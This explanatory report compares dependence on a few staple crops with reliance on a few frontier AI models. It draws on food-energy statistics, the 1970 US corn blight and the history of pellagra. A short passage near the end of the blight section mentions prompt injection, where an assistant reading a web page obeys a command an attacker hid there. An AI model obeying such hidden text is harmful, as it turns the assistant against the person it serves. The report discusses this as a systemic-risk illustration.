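# Staple-crop dependence as a model for reliance on a few frontier AI models

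## Staple crops, shared AI models and the argument from one to the other

A staple crop supplies a large share of a population's food energy. Rice, maize and wheat are the largest, and with about a dozen others they feed most of the world. The history of farming shows what can go wrong when people depend on too few crops, or on crops that are too similar. A disease may spread through a whole harvest, or a diet may provide plenty of energy but lack an essential nutrient. In the 2020s some writers on artificial intelligence began to use that history as a model for reliance on AI. A few companies train a few very large AI models and other firms build products on them, so many people rely on the same handful of systems, often without knowing it.

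The word "monoculture" links staple crops and shared AI models. In farming it means growing one crop, or one genetic type of it, over a large area. By extension, it means many users relying on one system. Testing this analogy is harder than drawing it, and has to start with what the crop statistics measure, which is less than people who quote them tend to assume.

### What the crop figures count

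The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published the standard figures in *Staple foods* in 1995. FAO reported that 15 of the more than 50,000 edible plants provide 90 percent of the world's food energy intake, and that rice, maize and wheat provide two-thirds of that 90 percent. These three cereals therefore provide 60 percent of the total.

Sixty percent looks too high beside FAO's own recent data. In FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, all cereals together account for 42.4 percent of the world's dietary energy supply in 2023. For 2021, FAO attributes 538 of the 2,978 kilocalories available per person per day to wheat and 520 to rice, or about 18 and 17 percent. *Facts & Figures on Food and Biodiversity*, from Canada's International Development Research Centre, puts the share from the three big cereals at just over 50 percent.

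Much of the gap arises because IDRC counts only energy from plants, while FAO's balance sheets count the whole food supply. In 2023 livestock products made up 16.5 percent of that supply and fish another 1.2 percent. Without these, the cereal share rises from 42 to about 52 percent, which is close to IDRC's number. FAO's wording does not limit the 1995 figure to plant energy, but the figure probably covers only that, since 15 crops could hardly provide 90 percent of all food energy if animals provided anything like their present share.

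Some of the remaining difference reflects changes in diet over time. The diet chart that accompanies the 1995 figure covers 1988–90, and between 2010 and 2023 the cereal share of energy fell by 2.5 percentage points, while the share from oil crops and vegetable oils rose by 1.4. The treatment of animal feed also matters. Only 45 percent of the cereal supply went directly to food in 2023, and 35 percent went to animals, so counting the meat and milk produced from grain as part of its contribution gives a larger share than FAO's.

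Other sources count more or fewer than fifteen crops. According to a later FAO text, 30 species provide 95 percent of human food energy needs, which is roughly consistent with the older figure because many minor crops each contribute a little. Down To Earth's *Over half of global crop production dependent on just 9 crops*, a news report on an FAO assessment of March 2025, covers production rather than food energy, and the nine crops that make up 60 percent of production include sugar cane and sugar beet. *How many plants feed the world?* counts 103 species, because it starts from each country's food supply instead of global production and considers weight, protein and fat as well as calories. *Increasing homogeneity in global food supplies and the implications for food security* (Khoury, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2014) used the same four measures and found 94.

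The claim that a handful of crops feeds the world is largely a claim about calories, as FAO's *The plants that feed the world* (2023) points out. FAO's statistics cover about 255 food plants. Onions supply hardly any energy, but by weight they contribute significantly to the food supply of 150 countries. Energy is the right measure for assessing the risk of famine but the wrong one for vitamin deficiencies such as pellagra, a disease of people who lived mostly on maize.

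### Three levels of uniformity

All of these figures count species or crops. But a food supply can also be uniform because farmers grow few varieties within a species, or because varieties with different names and appearances all contain one component that breeders took from the same source. These kinds of uniformity don't always occur together. Khoury and colleagues note that the major cereals have fairly high varietal diversity in some regions, whereas banana growers mostly plant a handful of varieties, even though the banana gene pool is much more diverse. A shared component is harder to spot than a lack of species or varieties, because a farmer who compares seed catalogues will still see variety. Before the US corn blight of 1970, for example, hybrids from many seed companies had one inherited component in common.

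This is why one can infer so little about fragility from the FAO figure alone. Rice, maize and wheat could supply 60 percent of food energy whether farmers sowed thousands of varieties with different resistances or a single variety of each cereal. A new wheat fungus might destroy a small part of the harvest in the first case and most of it in the second. Concentration on a few species may even partly reflect robustness. FAO observes that staples typically suit local conditions, for instance by tolerating drought or pests, and that farmers often rely on them to reduce risk.

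The trend in crop species is more complicated than the word "narrowing" suggests. Khoury and colleagues studied 152 countries between 1961 and 2009 and found that the typical national food supply came to include more crops, with the leading crop less dominant than before. Over the same period, the average similarity between countries' food supplies rose by 35.7 percent. Similarly, a business could have more AI models to choose from every year, while businesses everywhere choose from the same list.

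### Base models and what companies build on them

A base model is a large trained AI model on which many products and specialised models depend. A base model for text is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer feeds it a vast amount of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess to improve the next one. This training takes a great deal of computing power. The result is a general-purpose system that can continue almost any piece of writing, and so can translate, summarise or write computer code.

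The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions or a body of legal documents. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing numbers rather than starting again, so a flaw in the base model may survive in every specialised version. Finally, a company makes a product that uses the model. A customer-service chatbot may be little more than ordinary software that sends the customer's words and some standing instructions to a model on the developer's computers, through a connection called an API, and then displays the reply. Its users may see only the name of the company that sells it.

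This report uses "base model" for what researchers usually call a "foundation model". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the common definition, a model that is trained on broad data and "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks". It also explains that these models are shared because training costs so much that a developer has to spread the cost over many uses. This sharing was already visible in 2022, when users downloaded BERT, an early language model, 24 million times in one month and hundreds of applications ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.

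A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. In late 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the enterprise market for language models accessed through an API. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution. It also leaves out consumer chatbots and models that firms run on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which together affect billions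 of people. It also reports that 64.5 percent of the "notable" models of 2024 came from the US and 24.2 percent from China. These shares count the models made in each country, regardless of how many people use them, so they don't measure how concentrated use is.

Comparing the 88 percent for three companies with the 60 percent for three cereals means little, because one is a share of a market and the other a share of calories, and because each company offers several models. Neither FAO's figure nor the market share measures how similar the crops or models it covers are.

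The three levels of uniformity in crops have counterparts in AI. Dependence on a few species corresponds to dependence on a few developers. Dependence on a few varieties corresponds to dependence on a few models, with many differently branded products running on the same one. The shared component corresponds to data and methods shared by separately built models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly distinguish the failure of a single widely adopted model, which they say creates a "monoculture effect", from the failure of several models together because their developers used similar data or designs.

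*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists three candidates for the shared component: the transformer, a network design that different models use; overlapping training text, such as the web archive Common Crawl; and similar fine-tuning methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) adds distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, two model families from other developers, and hobbyists and small teams have fine-tuned open models from five developers on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude. A firm that buys from two suppliers has some protection against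 trouble at either one, but it may have none against a mistake that both models picked up from the same web pages, or that one picked up from the other.

### The argument

Chin and colleagues compare market concentration in AI to over-reliance on a single crop, where one strain of blight can lead to starvation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from the protection that genetic diversity gives against deadly viruses, and see the danger in a weakness shared by a whole population, whether or not any one member is weak. *Culture in the Code* (2026) uses the related case of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, which treated the forest as a commodity and ended in dying forests. Others argue from "monoculture" without naming a crop, as prue (2025) does in *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

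*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal treatment of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. They argued that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Farmers are in the same position when they and all their neighbours pick the best seed on the market.

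Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Reliance is concentrated: many people depend on a few crops, or a few AI models.
2. The units they rely on (fields of maize, AI products) are alike.
3. Likeness makes their failures coincide.
4. Failures that coincide do more harm than the same number of failures scattered over time and place.
5. Therefore the whole ecosystem is fragile.

FAO's figure and the 88 percent estimate support only the claim about concentration, not the claims after it in the list. Likeness needs separate evidence and is hard to measure. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so an analyst has to decide how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of monoculture "can virtually disappear" depending on that baseline and on which models and questions the analyst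 includes. The likeness also has to be relevant to the failure being considered. Being the same height does not make maize plants more prone to a fungus, and two chatbots with the same cheerful manner need not make the same arithmetic errors.

A small calculation shows what the claim about harm involves. Suppose that a hundred AI products each fail on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, there is about one failure a day, and the chance of ten or more on any given day is below one in ten million. If they all run on one model and fail only when it fails, there are no failures on ninety-nine days in a hundred, and all hundred products fail on the remaining day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second the failures are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each were independent. Correlated failures are worse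 only if a hundred on one day do more damage than one a day for a hundred days.

Crop failures usually do more harm when they happen together, because a farmer whose field fails can buy grain from a neighbour only if the neighbour's field has not failed too. For AI, the harm from simultaneous failures presumably varies with the use. A clinic that loses its transcription tool for an afternoon can go back to typing, but a bank that planned to fall back on a second product may find that it runs on the same model as the first. However, a fault that affects everyone at once is hard to miss, and a single repair may remove it everywhere.

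"Fragile" also covers several different problems, and the crop record contains at least three. One is shared susceptibility, a weakness common to many units that does harm only when triggered. In the standard example, the corn blight, fields look healthy and may have excellent yields until the fungus arrives. The AI counterpart would be a flaw that lies dormant in many products until an unusual input or an attacker triggers it.

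A shared deficiency is something missing from what everyone relies on, and it does harm slowly, without a triggering event. Pellagra is one example, and beriberi, which struck people who lived on polished rice, is another. FAO warns, on the same page as its famous figure, that a staple does not meet a population's total nutritional needs. An AI counterpart might be a language or a body of local knowledge that is poorly represented in the training data of every major model. Nothing would break, but people would get slightly worse answers for years and might have nothing better to compare them with.

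The remaining risk is interrupted supply, where the food is sound but fails to arrive. Countries that import their grain face this risk, and it has grown. Exports rose from 16 percent of world cereal production in 2010 to 20 percent in 2023, according to FAO. An AI model can also become unavailable, either through an outage or because its developer withdraws it. prue points out that the vast majority of advanced AI work also depends on Nvidia processors, so a break in their supply chain could degrade many government systems at once.

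Concentration alone can interrupt supply, even when the things supplied are nothing alike. A town with one road into it can go hungry when the road floods, however many kinds of food the lorries carry. A second AI supplier is good insurance against an outage, but it will not fill a gap in the training data if both suppliers' data have the same gap. Its value against a shared susceptibility depends on whether the second model lacks the first one's weakness, which can be hard to tell. American farmers choosing among dozens of corn hybrids in the spring of 1970 had no easy way to find out whether the hybrids shared a weakness.

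## The 1970 corn blight: one component shared by many varieties

Most of those hybrids did share a weakness. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account of the 1970 and 1971 seasons, estimates that 85 to 90 percent of US corn in 1970 contained "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm", an inherited part of the cell that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. It also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of a familiar fungus, which could therefore attack most of the national crop even though farmers had planted many varieties.

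### Why seed companies wanted corn without pollen

A corn plant can pollinate itself because it has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears below. Producers of hybrid seed have to prevent this. They plant two inbred lines side by side and sell the seed that forms on one, the female line, when pollen from the other reaches it. By the end of the 1930s all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), and producing the seed meant removing the tassels from every plant in the female rows. Crews did much of this "detasseling" by hand.

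Plants with Texas cytoplasm produce no viable pollen, so seed companies don't have to remove their tassels. Bauer reports that companies had used it widely since the early 1960s to save labour. Farmers' corn still needed pollen to set grain, but breeders could use the other parent to supply genes in the cell nucleus that restore fertility. The restoration was nearly complete, which is why the method became so popular (Arun, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2011, *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*).

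Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It includes the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a few genes of their own. A corn plant inherits its cytoplasm only from its female parent, which made Texas cytoplasm easy to add to an existing inbred line. A breeder pollinated a Texas-cytoplasm plant with the chosen line, then pollinated each generation of offspring with that same line. Each cross halved the share of nuclear genes that came from the original Texas plant. After seven crosses that share was less than 1 percent on average, but the cytoplasm still came entirely from the Texas plant. The breeder now had nearly the same line as before, except that it no longer produced pollen.

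Hybrids from different companies could therefore differ in height, ripening time and yield and still have the same mitochondria. Their other genes did not vary much either. Six inbred lines went into the hybrids on at least 71 percent of US corn land in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). Whether the shared mitochondria or the similarity in other genes made the crop vulnerable matters for the analogy with AI.

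### One gene with two effects

The shared component was the cytoplasm, whose mitochondria carried a gene called T-urf13. The gene arose when pieces of other genes joined by accident. Cells use it to make a protein, URF13, which sits in the mitochondrion's inner membrane. A mitochondrion makes the cell's fuel by pumping hydrogen ions across this membrane and harnessing their flow back, so the membrane must not leak. The new fungal strain, race T, produces a poison called T-toxin. Arun and colleagues explain that when T-toxin interacts with URF13, hydrogen and calcium ions leak through the membrane and respiration breaks down. The cell dies and the fungus lives on the dead tissue, but corn without URF13 lacks the toxin's target.

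Researchers have not settled how the same protein stops a plant from making pollen. The plant makes URF13 in all its tissues, but without the fungus, mitochondria deteriorate only in the anthers, the organs that produce pollen. One hypothesis is that young anthers produce a substance that acts on URF13 much as T-toxin does. If so, male sterility results from the same kind of damage as the disease, confined to the anthers. A rival hypothesis is that URF13 impairs mitochondria on its own, with the greatest effect in the anthers.

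In corn, male sterility and sensitivity to the toxin have proved inseparable. Some descendants of Texas-cytoplasm plants regrown from tissue culture recovered their fertility, and those plants were also resistant to the toxin. In other species the two effects can be separated, and the sensitivity has been easier to transfer than the sterility breeders wanted. Arun and colleagues put T-urf13 into tobacco to make it male-sterile, but nearly all the plants were fertile. In earlier work by others, tobacco that expressed the gene throughout the plant was often sensitive to methomyl, an insecticide that acts on URF13 as the toxin does, but only 3 to 5 percent of the plants were sterile. Yeast and bacteria with the gene also became sensitive to methomyl.

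The fungus had changed too. Its older form, race O, was a minor nuisance that plant scientists had described in the 1920s. Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, report that race T has about 1.2 million extra letters of DNA, including the genes for making T-toxin. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, found these genes in the same arrangement in every race T strain they sequenced, which suggests that race T arose only once. The genes are absent from race O and from more than fifty related species, and nobody knows where they came from.

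### Warnings before 1970

Bauer writes that breeders did not know about the susceptibility when they first put Texas cytoplasm into commercial hybrids. They had several chances to learn of it later. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new race in the Philippines to 1961.

A clearer warning came from Wisconsin and involved another fungus. In the autumn of 1967 the plant pathologist Gayle Worf examined a seed producer's sick corn and found a disease that he and his colleagues named yellow leaf blight. The next spring was cool and wet, which suited the fungus. In seed fields across the state, the female rows, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the male rows beside them were hardly affected. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. Only those with Texas cytoplasm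 were susceptible. This is good evidence that the cytoplasm was at fault, rather than general inbreeding or the popularity of six lines. The toxin of the yellow leaf blight fungus also acts on URF13.

Worf presented the findings to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for sites at risk. By his account, written half a century later, the main distributor of inbred seed to the trade stood up and berated him. Worf had suggested only a partial change, and he was responding to a less destructive disease than the 1970 blight. Still, seed producers had already heard that one component could make otherwise good corn vulnerable to disease.

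### The 1970 season

In 1969 race T damaged Texas-cytoplasm corn in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. Between late February and June 1970 it spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and other southeastern states. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores north into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Infection began as tan spots on the lower leaves and, in favourable weather, could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

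Bauer lists three conditions that any plant disease needs: a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and weather that suits the pathogen. There would have been no widespread epidemic in 1970 if any of them had been missing. Texas cytoplasm had been common for years, with little harm, before race T spread through the Corn Belt. The western Corn Belt also had the cytoplasm, but drought limited the blight there.

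On July 1 forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels an acre. The December estimate was 71.7, about 14 percent lower. Total production fell roughly 700 million bushels short of an original forecast of 4.8 billion. Bauer attributes this shortfall to blight and severe drought together, though it is often blamed on the blight alone, and warns that the blight's share is hard to estimate.

Other figures for the loss use different baselines. According to the revised data in USDA's *Field Crops Estimates by States 1969–74*, the yield fell 16 percent, from 85.9 bushels per acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970. The harvest fell by only 11 percent, or 535 million bushels, because farmers harvested more land. *When the Corn Died*, a trade-press article by Shike, reports that the blight "ravaged" a quarter of the crop, which may refer to the share that was diseased rather than the share that was lost.

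The damage is easy to miss on a national chart. *Blight is right*, a blog post on agricultural biodiversity, describes how a speaker at an international maize research centre showed colleagues about seventy years of US yields with the dates removed, and none of them could pick out the blight year. The post also includes a graph without the long upward trend, in which 1970 stands out more, though less than the drought of 1988 or the floods of 1993. It calls the weather in 1970 "just fine", which is hard to reconcile with the drought Bauer describes. National averages also hide local damage, and Bauer notes that many fields were nearly a total loss.

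Stored grain from earlier harvests softened the effect on supply. The average price farmers received rose from $1.16 to $1.33 a bushel, then fell to $1.08 after the next harvest. The higher price made the whole 1970 crop worth slightly more than the larger 1969 crop, although farmers whose fields had died had nothing to sell.

Almost nine-tenths of the crop had the weakness, and about a seventh of the expected harvest was lost, some of it to drought. The shared component determined how much of the crop the blight could damage, but the weather and the path of the spores kept the actual damage well below that limit. Counting the AI products that share a flawed component would likewise estimate exposure, which could be far higher than the eventual loss.

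### How much of the recovery was luck

American corn yields reached a record 88.1 bushels an acre in 1971, by USDA's revised figures. Production rose 36 percent over 1970, with about a third of the increase coming from extra land and the rest from better yields. The recovery was due mostly to the weather, although it looks like the result of a quick technical fix.

Seed companies could not replace Texas cytoplasm everywhere at once, because seed takes a growing season to produce. Outside the Deep South, growers planted 5 to 20 percent more resistant seed than expected. According to a reader's comment under *Blight is right*, resistant seed may have covered as much as half the acreage, which would still leave much of the corn susceptible. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. By the end of July observers had reported it in several hundred counties.

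However, a warm, dry spring had let farmers plant ten days to two weeks earlier than usual, so in many areas the crop was nearly mature before the infection became serious. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the fungus while the ears filled well. In late August, about 55 percent of Corn Belt acreage had slight or mild infection, but only about 5 percent of surveyed acreage had severe infection.

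Bauer considers the weather the most important factor of the season, and the Corn Blight Watch Experiment supports this view. It surveyed fields every two weeks and mapped those with Texas cytoplasm, the susceptible kind, separately. At the end of July even these fields showed mostly mild infection, which resistant seed cannot explain. Resistant seed did help, because growers in Illinois, Indiana and the other areas that the blight had hit hardest planted more of it. When severe infection developed there in August, relatively few fields were susceptible.

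Changing the seed provided the lasting cure. Bruns reports that companies gave up Texas cytoplasm in 1971 and returned to detasseling. By 1972 the yield had reached 97 bushels, and race T was no longer a serious problem in the United States. If the summer weather of 1971 had been less favorable to the crop, the epidemic would probably have caused a second bad year, even though its cause was known and a remedy was already on sale.

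### The standard lesson and a reply to it

Most plant scientists took the epidemic as a warning about genetic uniformity. In 1972 the plant pathologist Arnold Ullstrup wrote, "Never again should a major cultivated species be molded into such uniformity" (reprinted in Truthdig's *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*). The same year, the US National Academy of Sciences published *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, which recommended that breeders diversify the genetic foundations of the main crops. According to *Better Collection and Maintenance Procedures Needed to Help Protect Agriculture's Germplasm Resources*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), the Academy found that American crops were highly vulnerable because of their uniformity. Textbooks and review articles, including the 2025 paper *Plant protection, the Cinderella of the one health strategy?*, still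 draw this lesson.

In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) object to the part of this story that blames breeders and seed companies for a grievous error. They see the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They stress that it lasted only one year and credit careful, timely public research with ending it.

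The research was fast. Arthur Hooker at the University of Illinois noticed the problem in the autumn of 1969, and experiments in April 1970 identified both the cause and the remedy, according to an article quoted under *Blight is right*. That was before the 1970 epidemic reached the Corn Belt, but too late to change what farmers planted that spring. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg's criticism of public science. He argued that public research had become subordinate to private seed companies, and that this had endangered the harvest in the first place. The remedy was also slow to spread, and South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm only after their own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

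The claim of bad luck is partly right. If race T arose only once, with toxin genes that none of its relatives have, then its appearance was a rare event that no breeder could have forecast. But yellow leaf blight had already exposed the same weakness, and the trade had heard about it. There was also a precedent from the 1940s, when American farmers adopted oats with a gene from the variety Victoria that protected against crown rust. A relative of the corn blight fungus then devastated those oats in twenty states. Condon and colleagues explain that this relative's toxin triggers a self-destruct response in the plant that depends on the rust-resistance gene. Adopting Texas cytoplasm was reasonable in the early 1960s, but its presence in almost nine-tenths of the crop after 1968 is harder to attribute to luck.

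The standard lesson also needs correcting, because "uniformity" is too broad. The National Research Council points out that a uniform crop is not necessarily vulnerable, and that genetically dissimilar crops can be if they share one susceptible trait. The American chestnut was genetically varied, yet an imported fungus virtually destroyed it. *Blight is right* argues that the diversity that mattered in the corn blight was in the relevant genes, and that for Texas cytoplasm there was almost none. A farmer who had planted ten very different hybrids would have gained little protection if all ten had Texas cytoplasm, while a farmer with a single hybrid and normal cytoplasm would have been fairly safe from race T, though perhaps not from the next disease.

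### What the blight predicts for AI

In 1979 Pat Mooney, a critic of the seed industry, complained that the proliferation of brand names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of commercial corn. Applied to AI, his complaint becomes a testable prediction that failures will follow shared components rather than brands. Anyone estimating how many AI products could fail together should therefore count the base models, training data and fine-tuning methods behind them. The prediction would be wrong if products with a common component were no more likely to fail in the same way than products without one, for instance because fine-tuning removed inherited flaws. Experiments can settle whether models with the same base pass traits to one another.

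Components are harder to count than brands. According to the National Research Council, information about the parentage of privately bred varieties is often unavailable, and the US Department of Agriculture stopped collecting figures on which varieties farmers plant. Developers of frontier models usually don't publish a full list of their training data either.

The blight also suggests looking for the weakness in a component that everyone adopted because it was useful. One reason is that a component nobody wants stays rare, so a flaw in it can't do much harm. Any flaw that affects most of a crop or most AI products is therefore bound to be in something popular. Texas corn and Victoria oats support the stronger claim that the useful property can itself be the weakness. But the weakness can also be a missing defence. Northern leaf spot, a corn disease caused by a relative of race T, attacks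 plants that lack a working enzyme to neutralise its toxin.

Language models' readiness to follow written instructions is a plausible AI case of the stronger kind, in which the useful trait is also the flaw. It makes the models useful as assistants, but an assistant reading a web page for someone may also obey a command that an attacker has hidden there. A developer can probably change a model faster than a seed company can grow new seed. But if the trait and the flaw are the same thing, even a quick repair will take away some of the model's usefulness. Seed companies got rid of the blight by giving up the cheaper method and paying for detasseling again.

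## Pellagra: enough food energy and a missing vitamin

Pellagra strikes people who have enough maize to eat but little else. It was common among the poor of southern Europe from the eighteenth century and in the American South in the early twentieth. Doctors sum up its course as "the four Ds": dermatitis, diarrhoea, dementia and death. People who live on this diet all lack the same vitamin, so pellagra can occur without a trigger such as corn blight or bad weather. Clay, Schmick and Troesken (2017) report in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* that healthy people took about six months to develop the disease and a better diet tended to clear it up within a few months.

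### Niacin that maize does not release

The missing vitamin is niacin (vitamin B3). Cells use it to make NAD+, a molecule they need to extract energy from food. A person can therefore eat enough calories and still lack a vitamin the body needs to use them.

Maize contains niacin, but most of it is bound to hemicellulose, a component of plant cell walls, in a form the body can't absorb. The body can also make NAD+ from tryptophan, which is plentiful in animal protein and scarce in maize. However, rats needed about fifty times as much tryptophan as niacin for a similar effect, according to *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* (Cercillieux, Ciarlo and Canto, 2022).

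Cooks in ancient Mexico and Central America soaked and cooked maize kernels in an alkaline solution, usually water with lime from burnt limestone. This process, now called nixtamalization, frees the niacin, and Peres (2016) says in *Malnourished* that it also makes the tryptophan available. The oldest known equipment for it dates from about 3,200 years ago, long after farmers first domesticated maize. Whole societies then lived on maize for millennia, apparently without pellagra, although nobody could have known what the lime did.

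Sailors and traders took maize across the Atlantic without the lime treatment. Revilla, Alves and colleagues (2022), in *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*, describe how European bakers substituted it for wheat in their usual bread recipes. Maize caught on where wheat grew badly, and on the coast of northwestern Spain it displaced millet, wheat and rye after 1630. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in 1735. Flamm (2021), in *Die Pellagra*, traces the disease through Spain, France, Italy and Romania, and finds it in the regions where the poor had come to eat little or nothing but maize.

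Many European doctors suspected maize but disagreed about what was wrong with it. One camp thought it was simply an inadequate food. Flamm writes that later evidence seemed to refute this, because an ordinary maize diet gave working country people enough protein. The diet did supply enough protein, but vitamins were still unknown. The rival camp blamed poisons in spoiled maize, and between 1904 and 1911 three Austrian provinces passed laws that provided for drying ovens and storehouses, but keeping maize dry would not have released its niacin. In France the physician Roussel, who did not know about niacin, pushed for other cereals and more livestock, and pellagra declined when peasants got wheat bread instead of maize bread.

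### Meal that kept longer

Poor Southerners had eaten cornmeal, salt pork and molasses for generations before American doctors began to report pellagra in large numbers. The first big outbreak came in 1906 at an asylum in Alabama, where a doctor recorded 88 cases and 57 deaths. Marks (2003), in *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra*, notes an argument by the historians Kenneth and Virginia Kiple that the disease had already been widespread but undiagnosed among enslaved people. Still, cases rose steeply after 1906, and an unchanged diet could hardly explain that.

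Frank (2022), in *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease*, follows the medical historian Alfred Bollet in blaming a new mill for pellagra. In 1900 and 1901 John Beall of Illinois patented a machine that stripped the germ from each kernel. The germ is oily and turns rancid, so meal without it kept longer and travelled better. But the germ also holds many of the grain's nutrients, and the new meal had much less niacin than stone-ground meal. Rice mills had caused outbreaks of beriberi in Asia in much the same way a generation earlier.

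Midwestern mills shipped this meal south by rail, particularly to the cotton-mill towns, where workers short of cash bought food on credit at the company store. In a survey of six South Carolina mill towns, almost 60 percent of residents ate shipped cornmeal every day, and 80 percent never ate local meal. Frank adds that these towns suffered much more from pellagra than nearby country districts where people still ground their own corn. He calls the case against the mill circumstantial but strong. It explains why people who thought they were eating the same food as their grandparents fell ill when their grandparents apparently had not.

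Clay and colleagues put pellagra's peak in 1928, with about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths a year in the South. The first version of their paper explains that the case count is an estimate, based on the 6,824 deaths in the national statistics and an assumption that 3 percent of patients died. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Pellagra* gives about 3 million cases and 100,000 deaths from 1906 to 1940, which implies nearly the same fatality rate. Marks cites estimates of only two to eleven cases per death, which would mean between 200,000 and 1.1 million cases for 100,000 deaths. The death toll is much more reliable than the case count. If anything, it is too low, because southern states were slow to join the national system for registering deaths.

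The deficiency did not affect everyone equally. According to Marks, half of those who died were African-American and more than two-thirds were women.

### Goldberger's evidence

In 1914 the US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger, a specialist in infectious disease, in charge of its pellagra research. He soon noticed that asylum inmates developed pellagra but the staff did not. At the state hospital in Jackson, Mississippi, 98 patients had died of it in under four years. One patient had developed it after 15 years there and another after 20, but Goldberger found no cases among 126 nurses and attendants who had worked there for one to five years. An infection that spread among patients should have reached the nurses too, especially since they lived on the wards at many of these institutions.

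In *The Etiology of Pellagra*, Goldberger (1914) proposed that the difference lay in the food. At some asylums the staff and inmates seemed to eat the same meals, but he argued that the nurses could choose the best and most varied items for themselves and had chances to buy extra food. He also concluded that people could get pellagra without eating corn, though he thought even the best corn was harmful when it made up a large part of the diet.

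He then tested the idea at two crowded orphanages in Jackson, which had 79 and 130 cases in 1914. That September his team added milk, eggs, fresh meat, beans and peas to the children's diet and cut down the corn and syrup. They asked the orphanages to leave sanitation unchanged, even though one had unscreened privies and polluted soil. The team could follow 67 patients at the first orphanage and 105 at the second for a full year after their illness. Pellagra normally came back every spring, but *The Prevention of Pellagra* (Goldberger, Waring and Willets, 1915) reports no relapses among the 67 and only one among the 105. Frank reports that when the money for the better diet ran out, the disease returned to 40 percent of the children at one orphanage.

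The experiment had no untreated orphanages for comparison, but the relapse makes it unlikely that the improvement was due to a lucky year. Because many foods were changed at once, the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered. Goldberger and Tanner later acknowledged this, and thought that the fresh meat and milk were probably responsible.

Goldberger also tried to produce the disease. At a Mississippi prison farm with no known history of pellagra, eleven convicts volunteered to live on a restricted diet in return for pardons. They ate biscuits, grits, cornbread, rice, syrup, cabbage and sweet potatoes, without meat, milk, eggs or beans. *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra*, a notice in a medical journal of December 1915, calls the food "bountiful and more than sufficient to sustain life". After about five months, six of the eleven had the characteristic rash.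 None of the other prisoners did, including twenty the doctors watched as controls. The notice also records that the volunteers had better quarters than the other convicts, which makes dirt an unlikely explanation.

### Why many doctors still blamed an infection

Some evidence supported the infection theory. The Thompson-McFadden Commission, a privately funded inquiry that began work in South Carolina in 1912, found most pellagra in districts with primitive privies and hardly any in districts with sewers. *Prevalence of Pellagra* (1914), a report from a medical meeting, says that new cases arose mainly near existing ones. Infection could explain both patterns, but so could diet, if poor families, who lived close together and had no sewers, bought the same cornmeal from the same store.

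The commission found that people who consumed more dairy food had less pellagra, but dismissed the link because milk did not protect everyone. According to Hung, writing in the medical humanities journal *Hektoen International*, it also rejected a dietary cause because breastfed infants rarely had pellagra, though they did get beriberi. In addition, white people in the commission's data had pellagra more often than Black people, whose diet the investigators assumed was worse. These findings count against the theory that anyone with a poor diet falls ill, but they don't rule out a single missing nutrient that small differences in food could supply.

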